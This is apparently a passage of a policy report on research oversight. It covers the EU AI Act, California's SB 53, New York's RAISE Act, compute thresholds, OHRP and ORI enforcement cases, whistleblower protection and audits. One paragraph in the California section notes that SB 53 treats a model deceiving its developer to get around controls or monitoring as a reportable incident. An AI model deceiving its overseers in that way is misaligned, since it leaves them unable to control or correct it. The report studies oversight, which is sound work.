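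The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test a high-risk AI system on people outside the laboratory, such as software that ranks job applicants, must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the test as approved, unless national law rules this out. China's measures also set a 30-day deadline for committees, but do not treat a missed deadline as approval.

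The other conditions resemble those for medical research. Participants must normally give informed consent and may leave at any time. The company must protect vulnerable people and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Police can test some systems without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved. Any ethics review required by other laws still applies.

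National authorities can inspect these tests without warning. Under Article 76, they can suspend or end a test, or order changes to it, if the company breaks the conditions or reports a serious incident. The Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, under a plan agreed with the authorities. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

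Only high-risk systems need this approval. The Act's list of them covers uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, so an ordinary chatbot companion would usually fall outside it. A company could test one on lonely customers without asking a market surveillance authority. If the product were on sale, the Act would still ban harmful manipulation and require that users know they are talking to a machine.

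The timetable also weakens the approval rule. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until those duties apply, a company may find it easier to launch hiring software than to ask for permission to test it.

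The Act's fines were designed mainly for products. A company that uses a banned AI practice faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3% for breaches of certain other duties, but these do not include the testing rules in Article 60. Each member state therefore sets its own penalty for a company that tests a hiring system without approval, and the fine may be much smaller in one country than in another.

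The Omnibus partly closes this gap. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those missing from the list. It can also inspect premises, order a company to keep its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. Under the amended text, companies must still send their testing plans to national authorities, so it is unclear how the AI Office and those authorities would divide responsibility for a case of unapproved testing.

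The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers that put such models on the EU market must document them. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model and requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Omnibus did not delay these duties, enforcement powers or fines.

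None of these duties requires a developer to get approval to train a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for the most powerful group. It may learn this before training ends, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply before continuing. If the developer never sells the model and uses it only for internal research, the duties may not apply.

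### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly govern disclosure by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Neither law requires approval before research starts.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models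 internally.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible because safety researchers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and having to report it every time they succeeded would discourage them from trying.

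The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what it must, makes a materially false statement about these risks or breaks its own safety framework. The last provision could let the state enforce a company's internal approval process. If a framework requires a safety committee to approve any experiment on a model's ability to make biological weapons, and a team starts one without asking, the company has broken its framework and the attorney general can seek a penalty.

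As with the box on OHRP's old form, the company decides how far this power reaches. It can decline to promise committee approval, or drop the promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general would also have to find out that the team had skipped the committee, which SB 53's whistleblower protections make somewhat more likely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 report by the trade publication The Paypers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

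A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company in this group. The embarrassment of a public case would probably hurt most of them more than the fine.

### The problem of computing thresholds

Both state laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its category for the most powerful models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that amount.

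Such thresholds are useful because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, but can't know exactly what the model will be able to do. They would be particularly useful under a law that required approval before training, as in the permit systems some people have proposed, because regulators would need to know which projects to review before there was a model to test.

But computation has become a poor measure of capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier of AI. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation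 Claude models used.

These models may therefore fall below the threshold of laws written for models like them. The comparison is not exact, because SB 53 also counts the computation that a developer uses to refine an earlier model, and Anthropic may have counted differently. Anthropic could still be covered, because a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer and must have a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to report incidents concern frontier models, so they might not cover a more capable model that took less computation to train. A company that trained all its models efficiently enough to stay below the threshold could avoid the law altogether.

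A lower threshold would cover these models again, but only for a while. If developers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below the American threshold without being any less dangerous. Each time legislators lowered the threshold to keep up, they would also cover more of the ordinary projects run by smaller companies and universities.

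Regulators can combine the computing threshold with other tests. The European Commission can place a model in the most powerful group because of its capabilities or reach, even if training it took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. A California state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to act on its advice. China's measures avoid the problems of a computing threshold by using "ethical risk" instead, but that term is much vaguer than a number, so researchers may find it harder to tell whether they need approval.

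### Washington's action in June 2026

No general US federal law requires approval for AI research, but the government has shown it can act quickly against a finished model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the result was in practice a licensing system, regardless of the order's wording.

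If so, the system licenses the release of models. Anthropic had not needed federal approval to develop either model, and it was already selling both when the department acted. A company that fears losing access to its customers may become more careful about what it builds, much as a drug company runs its trials with the FDA in mind. But a ban on release would do little to deter a company that never intended to release its model.

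The US government could in principle use export controls to restrict who works on an AI model before its release. American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. This would be a clumsy way to oversee research, because the restrictions would depend on researchers' nationality, and a team of Americans could continue the same experiment.

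## How a complaint becomes an investigation and a finding

An overseer cannot act on a breach it never hears about, even if it has all the legal powers it needs. OHRP learns of most breaches from volunteers, research staff, and institutions reporting their own failures, and it relies on those institutions to do much of the investigating.

### From complaint to determination letter

Suppose the psychologist studying AI companions has a grant from HHS and has started admitting sixteen-year-olds without approval. A research assistant who enrols the volunteers decides to report her. The Office for Human Research Protections explains what would happen next in *OHRP's Compliance Oversight Assessments* (2024).

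The assistant writes to OHRP. She can do so anonymously, or give her name and ask OHRP to keep it from the university. OHRP generally investigates only a "substantiated" complaint, one with enough evidence to support its claim that someone broke the rules. A rumour would not be enough, but enrolment records with dates of birth probably would be.

OHRP then checks whether it has jurisdiction. It has jurisdiction over the companion study because of the HHS grant. If a foundation had paid for the work and the university had signed the new assurance form, OHRP would have to stop here. When another agency, such as the FDA, also has jurisdiction, OHRP consults that agency or passes the complaint to it.

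If OHRP decides to investigate, it sends the university an inquiry letter describing the complaint and the rules that the psychologist may have broken. It asks the university to send a written response and supporting records by a set date, to investigate the matter itself and, if the university finds a breach, to propose a corrective action plan. OHRP can order the research to stop immediately if volunteers may be in danger, but it rarely does.

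The university therefore investigates first. Its staff might question the psychologist and compare the consent forms with the chat logs. OHRP reads what the university sends and can then interview researchers and committee members, hire expert consultants or visit the site. It sends further questions until it knows enough to decide. OHRP sets deadlines for the university's answers but none for itself, and acknowledges that its investigations vary widely in length.

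After investigating, OHRP sends the university a determination letter with its conclusions and posts the letter on its website. If OHRP finds non-compliance, it keeps the case open until it is satisfied with the corrective action plan. For the companion study, a plan might include age checks, staff training and a letter to the teenagers' parents.

The university, its ethics committee or the person who complained can ask OHRP's director to reconsider. OHRP's procedure doesn't give the psychologist this option, even though the letter could badly damage her career. The procedure is directed at the institution because the institution signed the assurance.

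OHRP handles many problems without a formal investigation. If a volunteer complains about inconsistent payments, for example, OHRP may contact the university, and it generally issues no determination letter. When a trial is still running, OHRP may work with the funder and the researchers to fix the problem faster. The department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that between 2010 and 2015 OHRP opened fewer formal evaluations over time and used these other methods more. It warned that not disclosing some of this work could make OHRP's oversight look weaker than it was.

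### A death at the New York State Psychiatric Institute

The New York State Psychiatric Institute is the flagship site of Columbia University's psychiatry department, according to Inside Higher Ed. In 2021, a participant in one of the institute's drug trials died by suicide. OHRP described the case in a letter to the institute dated June 23, 2023.

The trial compared L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, with a placebo in depressed people aged 59 or over whose thinking or walking had slowed. The plan approved by the ethics committee excluded anyone taking antidepressants, but the researchers enrolled some people who were taking them and then weaned them off. The participant who died had been weaned off in this way, had then spent three weeks without medication, and was in the placebo group. Stopping antidepressants can raise the risk of suicide, as The Transmitter's *FDA describes 'objectionable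 conditions' at New York State Psychiatric Institute* explains. The consent form mentioned neither the weaning nor this risk.

The trial had approval, but the researchers had gone beyond it. Bret Rutherford, the Columbia psychiatrist who led the trial, told his funder that weaning people off medication was standard in his clinic. He said he had discussed it in his grant application, but the wording had been "inadvertently omitted" from the form the committee saw. Anyone who compared the application with the form could have spotted the problem before the first volunteer enrolled.

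The committee learned of the death on 26 July 2021 and suspended enrolment in August. The institute reported the death to OHRP on 23 August. The funder, the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), then read the approved plan and consent form. On 26 October it warned OHRP that the institute's report had left out important details, including that the researchers had taken ten participants off their medication.

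Staff from OHRP and NIMH visited the institute from 29 November to 3 December. They interviewed researchers and committee members, read six months of minutes and watched a committee meeting. Some interviewees seemed unsure whether researchers could change participants' medication without mentioning it in the study plan.

The committee had also missed an obvious error in another of Rutherford's studies. It had asked him to describe the withdrawal of medication in both the plan and the consent form, but he added it only to the plan. The committee approved the form anyway, then approved it again at several later reviews. NIMH auditors checked the files of 45 participants in the L-DOPA trial and could not confirm the eligibility of 41 of them.

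In December 2021 OHRP extended its investigation to all the institute's HHS-funded studies. Audits and routine monitoring over the next eighteen months found more breaches, including some by other researchers. The institute paused all its research on people in June 2023. On 23 June OHRP restricted the institute's assurance for all HHS-supported research on people. The institute halted 417 studies, according to *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital* in Becker's Hospital Review, which cited the New York Times.

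The FDA conducted its own inspection. It told the ethics committee in a warning letter, *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024), that the committee should have reported the suicide and several serious breaches to the agency instead of leaving this to the researchers. The FDA also found that the committee had reviewed ten research plans at a 2019 meeting after its only non-scientist had left the room.

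OHRP lifted the restriction on 10 January 2025, after the institute agreed to rebuild its review system. In a letter that HHS published, OHRP described how the institute would hand its studies to an outside ethics committee while it reorganised and retrained its own. Staff and outside monitors would visit each study before recruitment and again after the first participant enrolled. Outside monitors would return after the third participant enrolled, and again six months after the first had enrolled. If they found a worrying problem, the researcher would have to stop enrolling people at once.

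OHRP closed the case on 17 April 2025, nearly three years and eight months after the institute's first report. The closure letter, also published by HHS, requires the institute to send monthly progress reports through at least December 2026. OHRP wrote that it intended to make a follow-up visit, "resources permitting".

### Twenty-two months from report to restriction

OHRP restricted the institute's research 22 months after receiving its report. For the first nine weeks, OHRP did not open an investigation. OHRP states in *DCO Activity Data*, its published caseload figures, that staff review every incident report within two business days to look for urgent dangers. But a suicide can happen in a depression trial even when the researchers follow every rule, and the institute had not told OHRP about the withdrawal of medication. OHRP opened the investigation only after a call from the funder,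 which had read the original documents.

Overseers then acted fairly quickly to protect Rutherford's other participants. NIMH suspended work on three of his other grants on 29 October, and by late November the institute's committee had suspended five of his studies.

The remaining delay is harder to defend. OHRP told the institute about weaknesses in its ethics committee on 3 December 2021, but did not restrict the institute's research for almost 19 more months. During that time, other researchers there were skipping safeguards or enrolling people who did not meet the approved criteria.

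OHRP had some reason to wait. Some of its evidence that the problems went well beyond one researcher arrived only in May and June 2023, and halting all of the institution's research in 2021 would have disrupted hundreds of studies, mostly because of one man's work. But OHRP could have restricted only part of the research or attached conditions to the institution's assurance, such as an outside monitor for every study that took people off medication.

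OHRP was also short-staffed. In a news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Lisa Buchanan, then director of OHRP's compliance division, said the case took up "probably 60-70% of our time". A second case of that size would have been more than the division could handle.

### How many cases OHRP handles

OHRP has since lost most of its staff. Steinbrook (2025), in *Undermining Federal Oversight of Research Ethics*, reported that it had about ten people that spring, down from about 40 at full strength. The government had laid off OHRP's director and disbanded the advisory committee SACHRP. A year later, the newsletter of 27 UNIHTED (2026), an advocacy group that includes current and former NIH staff, reported that OHRP still had ten employees, with no division directors, and was responsible for 13,000 institutions, or 1,300 for each employee. Both sources oppose the cuts,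 but they give similar staff numbers.

OHRP's active cases fell from 17 in early fiscal 2019 to 2 in late fiscal 2025, then rose to 3 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025).

| Fiscal year | Incident reports from institutions | Active cases, first quarter | Active cases, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 918 | 17 | 14 |
| 2020 | 903 | 14 | 11 |
| 2021 | 717 | 11 | 13 |
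| 2022 | 980 | 15 | 13 |
| 2023 | 1,036 | 13 | 13 |
| 2024 | 1,145 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 967 | 10 | 2 |
| 2026 (first quarter only) | 183 | 3 | – |

Most of the decline happened in fiscal 2025. Active cases fell from 10 to 5 between January and March 2025, and to 2 in the following quarter, when OHRP closed the Psychiatric Institute case. The timing suggests that the loss of staff contributed. But the figures don't show whether OHRP finished these cases properly or dropped some, and they exclude problems it handled informally.

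OHRP's complaint totals are easy to misread because the office changed how it counts them. Until 2022 it counted every complaint it received, including many that had nothing to do with research. It now counts only those about research on human subjects as the Common Rule defines it. The recorded total dropped from 782 in fiscal 2021 to 71 in fiscal 2022, and much of that drop came from the new method. In the last nine months of fiscal 2021, 133 of 433 complaints would have met the narrower definition.

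Comparisons since the change are more reliable. OHRP's count of complaints nearly tripled, from 44 in fiscal 2023 to 128 in fiscal 2025, while its active cases fell from 13 to 2. Some of the new complaints may have been weak, but research is unlikely to have become so much safer in two years that OHRP needed only two open cases.

### How the Office of Research Integrity handles misconduct

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) handles misconduct in research funded by the US Public Health Service, so it would not pursue the psychologist just for skipping an ethics committee. Its cases can end in public findings against named individuals, which makes it a useful comparison with OHRP.

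The university again goes first. It assesses the allegation, holds an inquiry to decide whether the evidence justifies a full investigation, and carries one out if it does. ORI opens a case when it receives the completed report. It reviews the evidence and applies the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which requires misconduct to be more likely than not and is much lower than the standard in a criminal court.

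A researcher accused by ORI can take the case to an administrative law judge. In *Office of Research Integrity, DAB CR6690* (2025), a judge at the HHS Departmental Appeals Board concluded from the undisputed facts that Ariel Fernandez had fabricated or falsified results, and recommended that a senior HHS official decide for ORI without a full hearing. OHRP's procedure offers no hearing before such a judge and names no standard of proof. These omissions are reasonable when OHRP only wants better consent forms, but less so when its decision could halt hundreds of studies.

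ORI's latest caseload figures are in its *Annual Report 2025*. The previous year's figures are in its *CY 2024 ORI Annual Report* (2025), which Martin and Merrill (2026) summarised for the law firm Holland & Knight.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Closed after a full investigation | 80 | 127 |
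| – ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |
| – No misconduct | 31 | 43 |
| – ORI declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |

The two findings for 2025 match the published case summaries. Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* (2025) reported two by mid-December, the fewest since at least 2006. The average is about ten a year.

Investigators found misconduct in 84 of the 127 cases, or about two-thirds. ORI made findings in two of these and "declined to pursue" the other 82. In a declined case, the university has found misconduct, but ORI has decided that a separate federal finding is unwarranted or that the university's own penalties are enough. Declining so many cases is harmful because the public and future employers may never learn what happened.

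Difficulties at ORI may explain some of the decline in findings. Retraction Watch reported that ORI's website listed about two dozen staff in March 2025, during the government's mass layoffs, and that ORI later removed the page. But ORI closed more cases in 2025 than in 2024. It issued fewer findings mainly because it declined to pursue nearly twice as many cases.

### Should institutions investigate themselves?

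Both offices depend on institutions to investigate their own researchers. There are good arguments for this arrangement. Ten people in Washington could not investigate researchers at 13,000 institutions, and universities hold the records, employ the witnesses, understand the research and can act within days. The Psychiatric Institute's committee suspended enrolment in the L-DOPA trial more than two months before OHRP opened its investigation. The institute's own audits later uncovered many of the breaches that led to the restriction.

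An honest investigation can cost the institution money and damage its reputation, so its officials may prefer a narrow explanation, such as one careless researcher, to one that implicates their own review system. The Psychiatric Institute's first report to OHRP did not mention that ten participants had been taken off medication. The Institute's committee was also judging events that it might have prevented by reading its own consent forms more carefully.

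An institution's report may be too vague to assess even if nobody meant to mislead. HHS's OHRP complained in its spring 2026 newsletter that incident reports often lack the details it needs. For example, it often has to ask whether the ethics committee or someone else ordered a suspension, and whether anyone at the institution judged the corrective action plan sufficient.

Institutions can also be too lenient with their researchers. In another case, described in a letter published by HHS, New York University told a researcher to take a course on their responsibilities as part of a corrective action plan. In September 2014 the university's committee approved two more of the researcher's studies. In January 2015 a new research coordinator and a postdoctoral fellow raised further concerns, including that a study doctor had signed blank prescriptions. OHRP's letter came in March 2022, seven years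 after they raised those concerns.

ORI's figures are some evidence to the contrary, since universities often do find their own researchers guilty. But the figures cover only the cases that universities took seriously enough to investigate fully. Blaming an individual also does a university much less damage than admitting that the whole system failed. One of ORI's two findings in 2025 was that Ryan Evanoff, a former scientific assistant at Washington State University, had falsified or fabricated DNA sequences (*Case Summary Evanoff Ryan*). The university could find against him without putting any of its other research at risk.

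An institution's investigation of itself works best when someone outside has independent evidence to check it against. NIMH could challenge the Psychiatric Institute's report because it had the grant application to compare with the approved plan. An overseer that received only the institution's summary would have had little basis for challenging the report.

### Why complaints matter more in AI research

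People outside the research team can notice an unapproved drug trial and complain about it, even if everyone on the team stays silent. Volunteers know that someone gave them an injection, and their families may notice if they fall ill. Pharmacists, funders and other doctors may have their own records.

An AI company can run a risky experiment that leaves no such trail. In the earlier example, a team tests a model's ability to make biological weapons and skips the committee approval that its company's safety framework requires. The experiment has no volunteers, and the company owns the computers, the logs and the model. It may never publish the results. Perhaps only the team and a few colleagues will know that the experiment took place.

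Even when an AI study involves people, they may not realise it. The Reddit users who argued with AI-written comments in the Zurich experiment could not complain about the study because they did not know it was happening. A lonely customer whose chatbot becomes clingier one week may not guess that the company is testing two versions.

Complaints from employees are therefore especially important in AI research. They already matter in laboratories. Retraction Watch's *Former lab tech earns federal funding ban years after leaving science* (2025) reported that Evanoff's misconduct came to light because a postdoctoral researcher noticed that her results did not match his. She could make that comparison in the ordinary course of her job, but AI companies often restrict information about their most advanced models to small groups, for good security reasons, so fewer colleagues can notice a breach.

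Anonymity is also less useful in small groups. If only five people knew about the biological weapons test, the company could narrow the source of a complaint to those five. The person who complained needs protection from retaliation even if the overseer never reveals her name.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Staff at American universities have some protection. A federal statute bars organisations with federal grants or contracts from punishing employees who report certain dangers or related breaches of the law to specified officials. ORI also responds to complaints of retaliation in misconduct cases. The revised misconduct rule requires universities to limit disclosure of the identities of witnesses, as well as those of accusers and the accused, according to Holland & Knight's *ORI Issues New Confidentiality Guidance Under The Revised Research Misconduct Regulations* (2026). But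 the university decides who needs to know those names, which may not reassure an employee accusing a powerful professor.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Breaking the company's published safety framework counts as a violation, so a safety engineer could report the unapproved biological weapons test even if nobody was hurt. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

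If the company punishes an employee for her report, she can sue. Once she shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her for legitimate reasons without it. This burden of proof helps employees considerably, because an employer can nearly always find some other fault to cite.

However, the list of protected recipients is short and excludes journalists, academics and the private organisations that evaluate AI models. This leaves a gap because some of those evaluators understand the models better than most government officials do and regularly talk to the companies' safety researchers.

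A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved one of these evaluators. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to OpenAI, an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

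The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

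The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to raise a genuine safety concern. OpenAI has good reasons to control sensitive information, because a leak about an unreleased model could help criminals or hostile governments. But it had a stake in the dispute it was investigating, much as universities do, and no equivalent of OHRP or ORI existed to review its conclusions.

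The dispute could affect complaints about unapproved research, even though the researchers have not publicly accused OpenAI of running an experiment without a required approval. An employee who later discovers such an experiment will probably remember that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and may not know whether the law would protect her. She would have a strong claim to protection under SB 53 if she told the attorney general, but might have none if she first asked a trusted contact at METR whether the experiment was dangerous.

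## How audits and inspections check research without a complaint

Overseers can find breaches by checking projects that nobody has reported. Medical regulators have done this for decades, although they visit few sites. In July 2026 the US government adopted a policy that will let it randomly audit biologists' written statements about their research. From 2028, Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors.

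### What medical auditors examine

An auditor of a medical study mostly compares records that ought to agree. The protocol, the plan that the ethics committee approved, states who may take part and what will happen to them. The consent form should describe the risks of that plan. The committee's minutes show who attended, what they discussed and how they voted. Source data are the original records of what happened to each volunteer, such as hospital charts, laboratory results and signed consent forms. If a volunteer's chart shows her first injection on 3 March but she signed the consent form on 5 March, the researcher treated her without written consent.

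Auditors need source data because a committee's files can be in order even when the researcher ignores them. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, the funder's auditors found the eligibility problems in the L-DOPA trial by checking the participants' own files.

Routine federal inspections concentrate on the committees. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, compared the two agencies that carry them out. One or more FDA inspectors visit the committee, read up to three protocols and up to a year of minutes, check its procedures and membership, and interview staff and members. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten people, in person or by video, to examine the institution's whole system for protecting volunteers. The team reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and at least six months of minutes, interviews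 researchers, and watches one or two committee meetings.

The number of files inspected strongly affects the chance of finding a problem. If a committee has mishandled one in five of its studies, an inspector who picks three at random has about a 51% chance of seeing only sound ones (0.8³). With 30 files, that chance falls to about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). The FDA's inspectors can improve their odds by choosing riskier studies, but three files are still a weak basis for judging a committee that reviews hundreds.

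Ten of the 11 committees that GAO interviewed also audited themselves regularly, but only four sent someone to observe meetings. A private body, AAHRPP, accredits about 200 American organisations and sends reviewers from similar institutions. Some experts and officials told GAO that these reviewers concentrate on policies and paperwork and don't audit the committee's decisions. OHRP and the FDA said they had no evidence that accreditation improves a committee's work.

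### How inspectors choose sites

The FDA and OHRP choose sites mainly by risk. The FDA uses a selection tool that gives heavy weight to how many protocols a committee reviews, and also considers when inspectors last came and what they found. OHRP considers how much government-supported research an institution does and whether it submits any incident reports. A large university that never reports problems may be failing to notice them.

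Under FDA guidance, inspectors should return within a year if they found serious breaches and within five years otherwise. FDA officials told GAO that they did not track whether they met these targets.

Choosing inspections by risk only works if the agency has good information about risk. Committees report how many protocols they have to a federal registry, and OHRP does not verify the counts. GAO found 96 organisations, running 301 committees between them, that had each entered identical figures for all of their own committees. One organisation with eight committees had entered its combined protocol total for each committee, making its workload appear eight times its actual size.

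Selecting sites at random requires no such data. It also gives every site some chance of a visit and shows how common breaches are across the whole system, which inspections of the riskiest sites cannot do. GAO does not describe random selection at either agency.

### How rarely inspectors visit

GAO counted about 2,300 ethics committees in the United States, run by about 1,800 organisations. OHRP told GAO that it aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged about 122 routine inspections a year, or 133 inspections in total, including some that followed allegations.

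| Fiscal years 2010–2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations under its oversight (2021) | 1,042 | 1,641 |
| Routine inspections | 1,469 | 29 |
| Inspections for cause | 130 | 59 |
| Average per year, both types | 133 | 7 |
| Share of organisations inspected per year | About 13% | Less than 1% |

Both agencies oversee many of the same organisations, so the columns overlap. Even at four routine inspections a year, OHRP would need about 410 years to visit every organisation it oversees.

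OHRP officials defended the low number by saying that recent routine inspections had not uncovered major systemic problems. GAO replied that the agency might be finding few problems because it inspected so few places. OHRP found that a committee had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections in those twelve years, which also gives some reason for concern. The FDA found breaches serious enough for official action in only 4% of its inspections, but the two rates use different thresholds, so they don't show that OHRP's committees were worse.

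Neither agency had worked out how many inspections would be enough. They also had not measured whether committees protect volunteers, partly because nobody has a proven way to do it. Inspections mostly test a committee's record-keeping. In 2009 GAO tried one method of testing committees' judgement, sending a fake protocol for an invented medical device to three independent committees, which review other organisations' research for a fee. One of the three approved the study and later closed.

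The FDA has since improved its approach. According to GAO's updates, which run to December 2025, the FDA calculated in 2024 that inspecting every committee once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times as many as it had the resources for. It also found that independent committees reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the committees it chose to inspect. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent committee at least every five years but has set no fixed timetable for the rest. It has expanded remote checks and is exploring AI tools that might let it inspect more committees.

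OHRP has made less progress. In December 2025 it was still developing a new way to choose sites, including a dashboard to show patterns in complaints and incident reports. It said staff cuts were slowing the work. OHRP is down to about ten people, so one inspection of the usual size would take almost all of its staff.

GAO also closed its recommendation on measuring whether committees are effective, after the health department brought experts together to discuss the options. The department adopted no new measure, so the question GAO raised in 2023 remains unanswered.

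### The 2026 policy on dangerous biology

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, will soon require American biologists to declare in writing whether a project is dangerous. The government may audit some of those who say it isn't.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research makes a virus or other biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries "of concern", or by institutions or people of concern elsewhere abroad. Earlier policies applied to a limited list of pathogens, but whether this one applies depends on what the research might lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide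 Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

Suppose a virologist wants a federal grant to study how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Before she applies, she must decide whether the project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to her answer in writing. If she thinks it could, she must weigh the risks and benefits with her university's review panel, which must have at least five experts and no members with a conflict of interest. If the agency is considering the grant, she and the panel must also write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.

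A university official certifies that the application is truthful, and the university attests that the virologist classified it correctly. The funding agency then reads the attestations for all the proposals it might fund, looking for dangerous projects that researchers missed. It sends potentially dangerous ones to a single government-wide review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a public health emergency or a case critical to national security, officials can ask for an answer within 30 days.

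If the virologist gets the grant, the university's panel checks her project at least once a year. If it turns out that the work may meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher could avoid most of this by filing a false negative attestation, a statement that her project does not fall under the rules. To discourage that, the review body "may randomly review and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations annually". A researcher who deliberately files a false one can lose her federal grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funds for up to five years. Her university may also be liable, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns that a false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims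 Act, a law against defrauding the government.

Under this wording, the review body could audit far fewer than 25%, or none. The policy calls the body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the federal agencies that fund the research will set it up, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. So although it will be independent of the virologist and her university, it will be less independent of the agency that wants to fund her.

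Auditors may also struggle to say which attestations are false. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate matters. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". Two competent virologists could disagree about whether a 2% chance is trivial, so an auditor could hardly accuse either of lying.

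The policy has little power over privately funded research. Universities and companies that receive federal life sciences funds must look for dangerous research in all their laboratories and report any privately funded cases each year. An organisation that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although not doing so could count against it if it later applies for funds. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would require "additional statutory action", and leaves a working group to explore the options.

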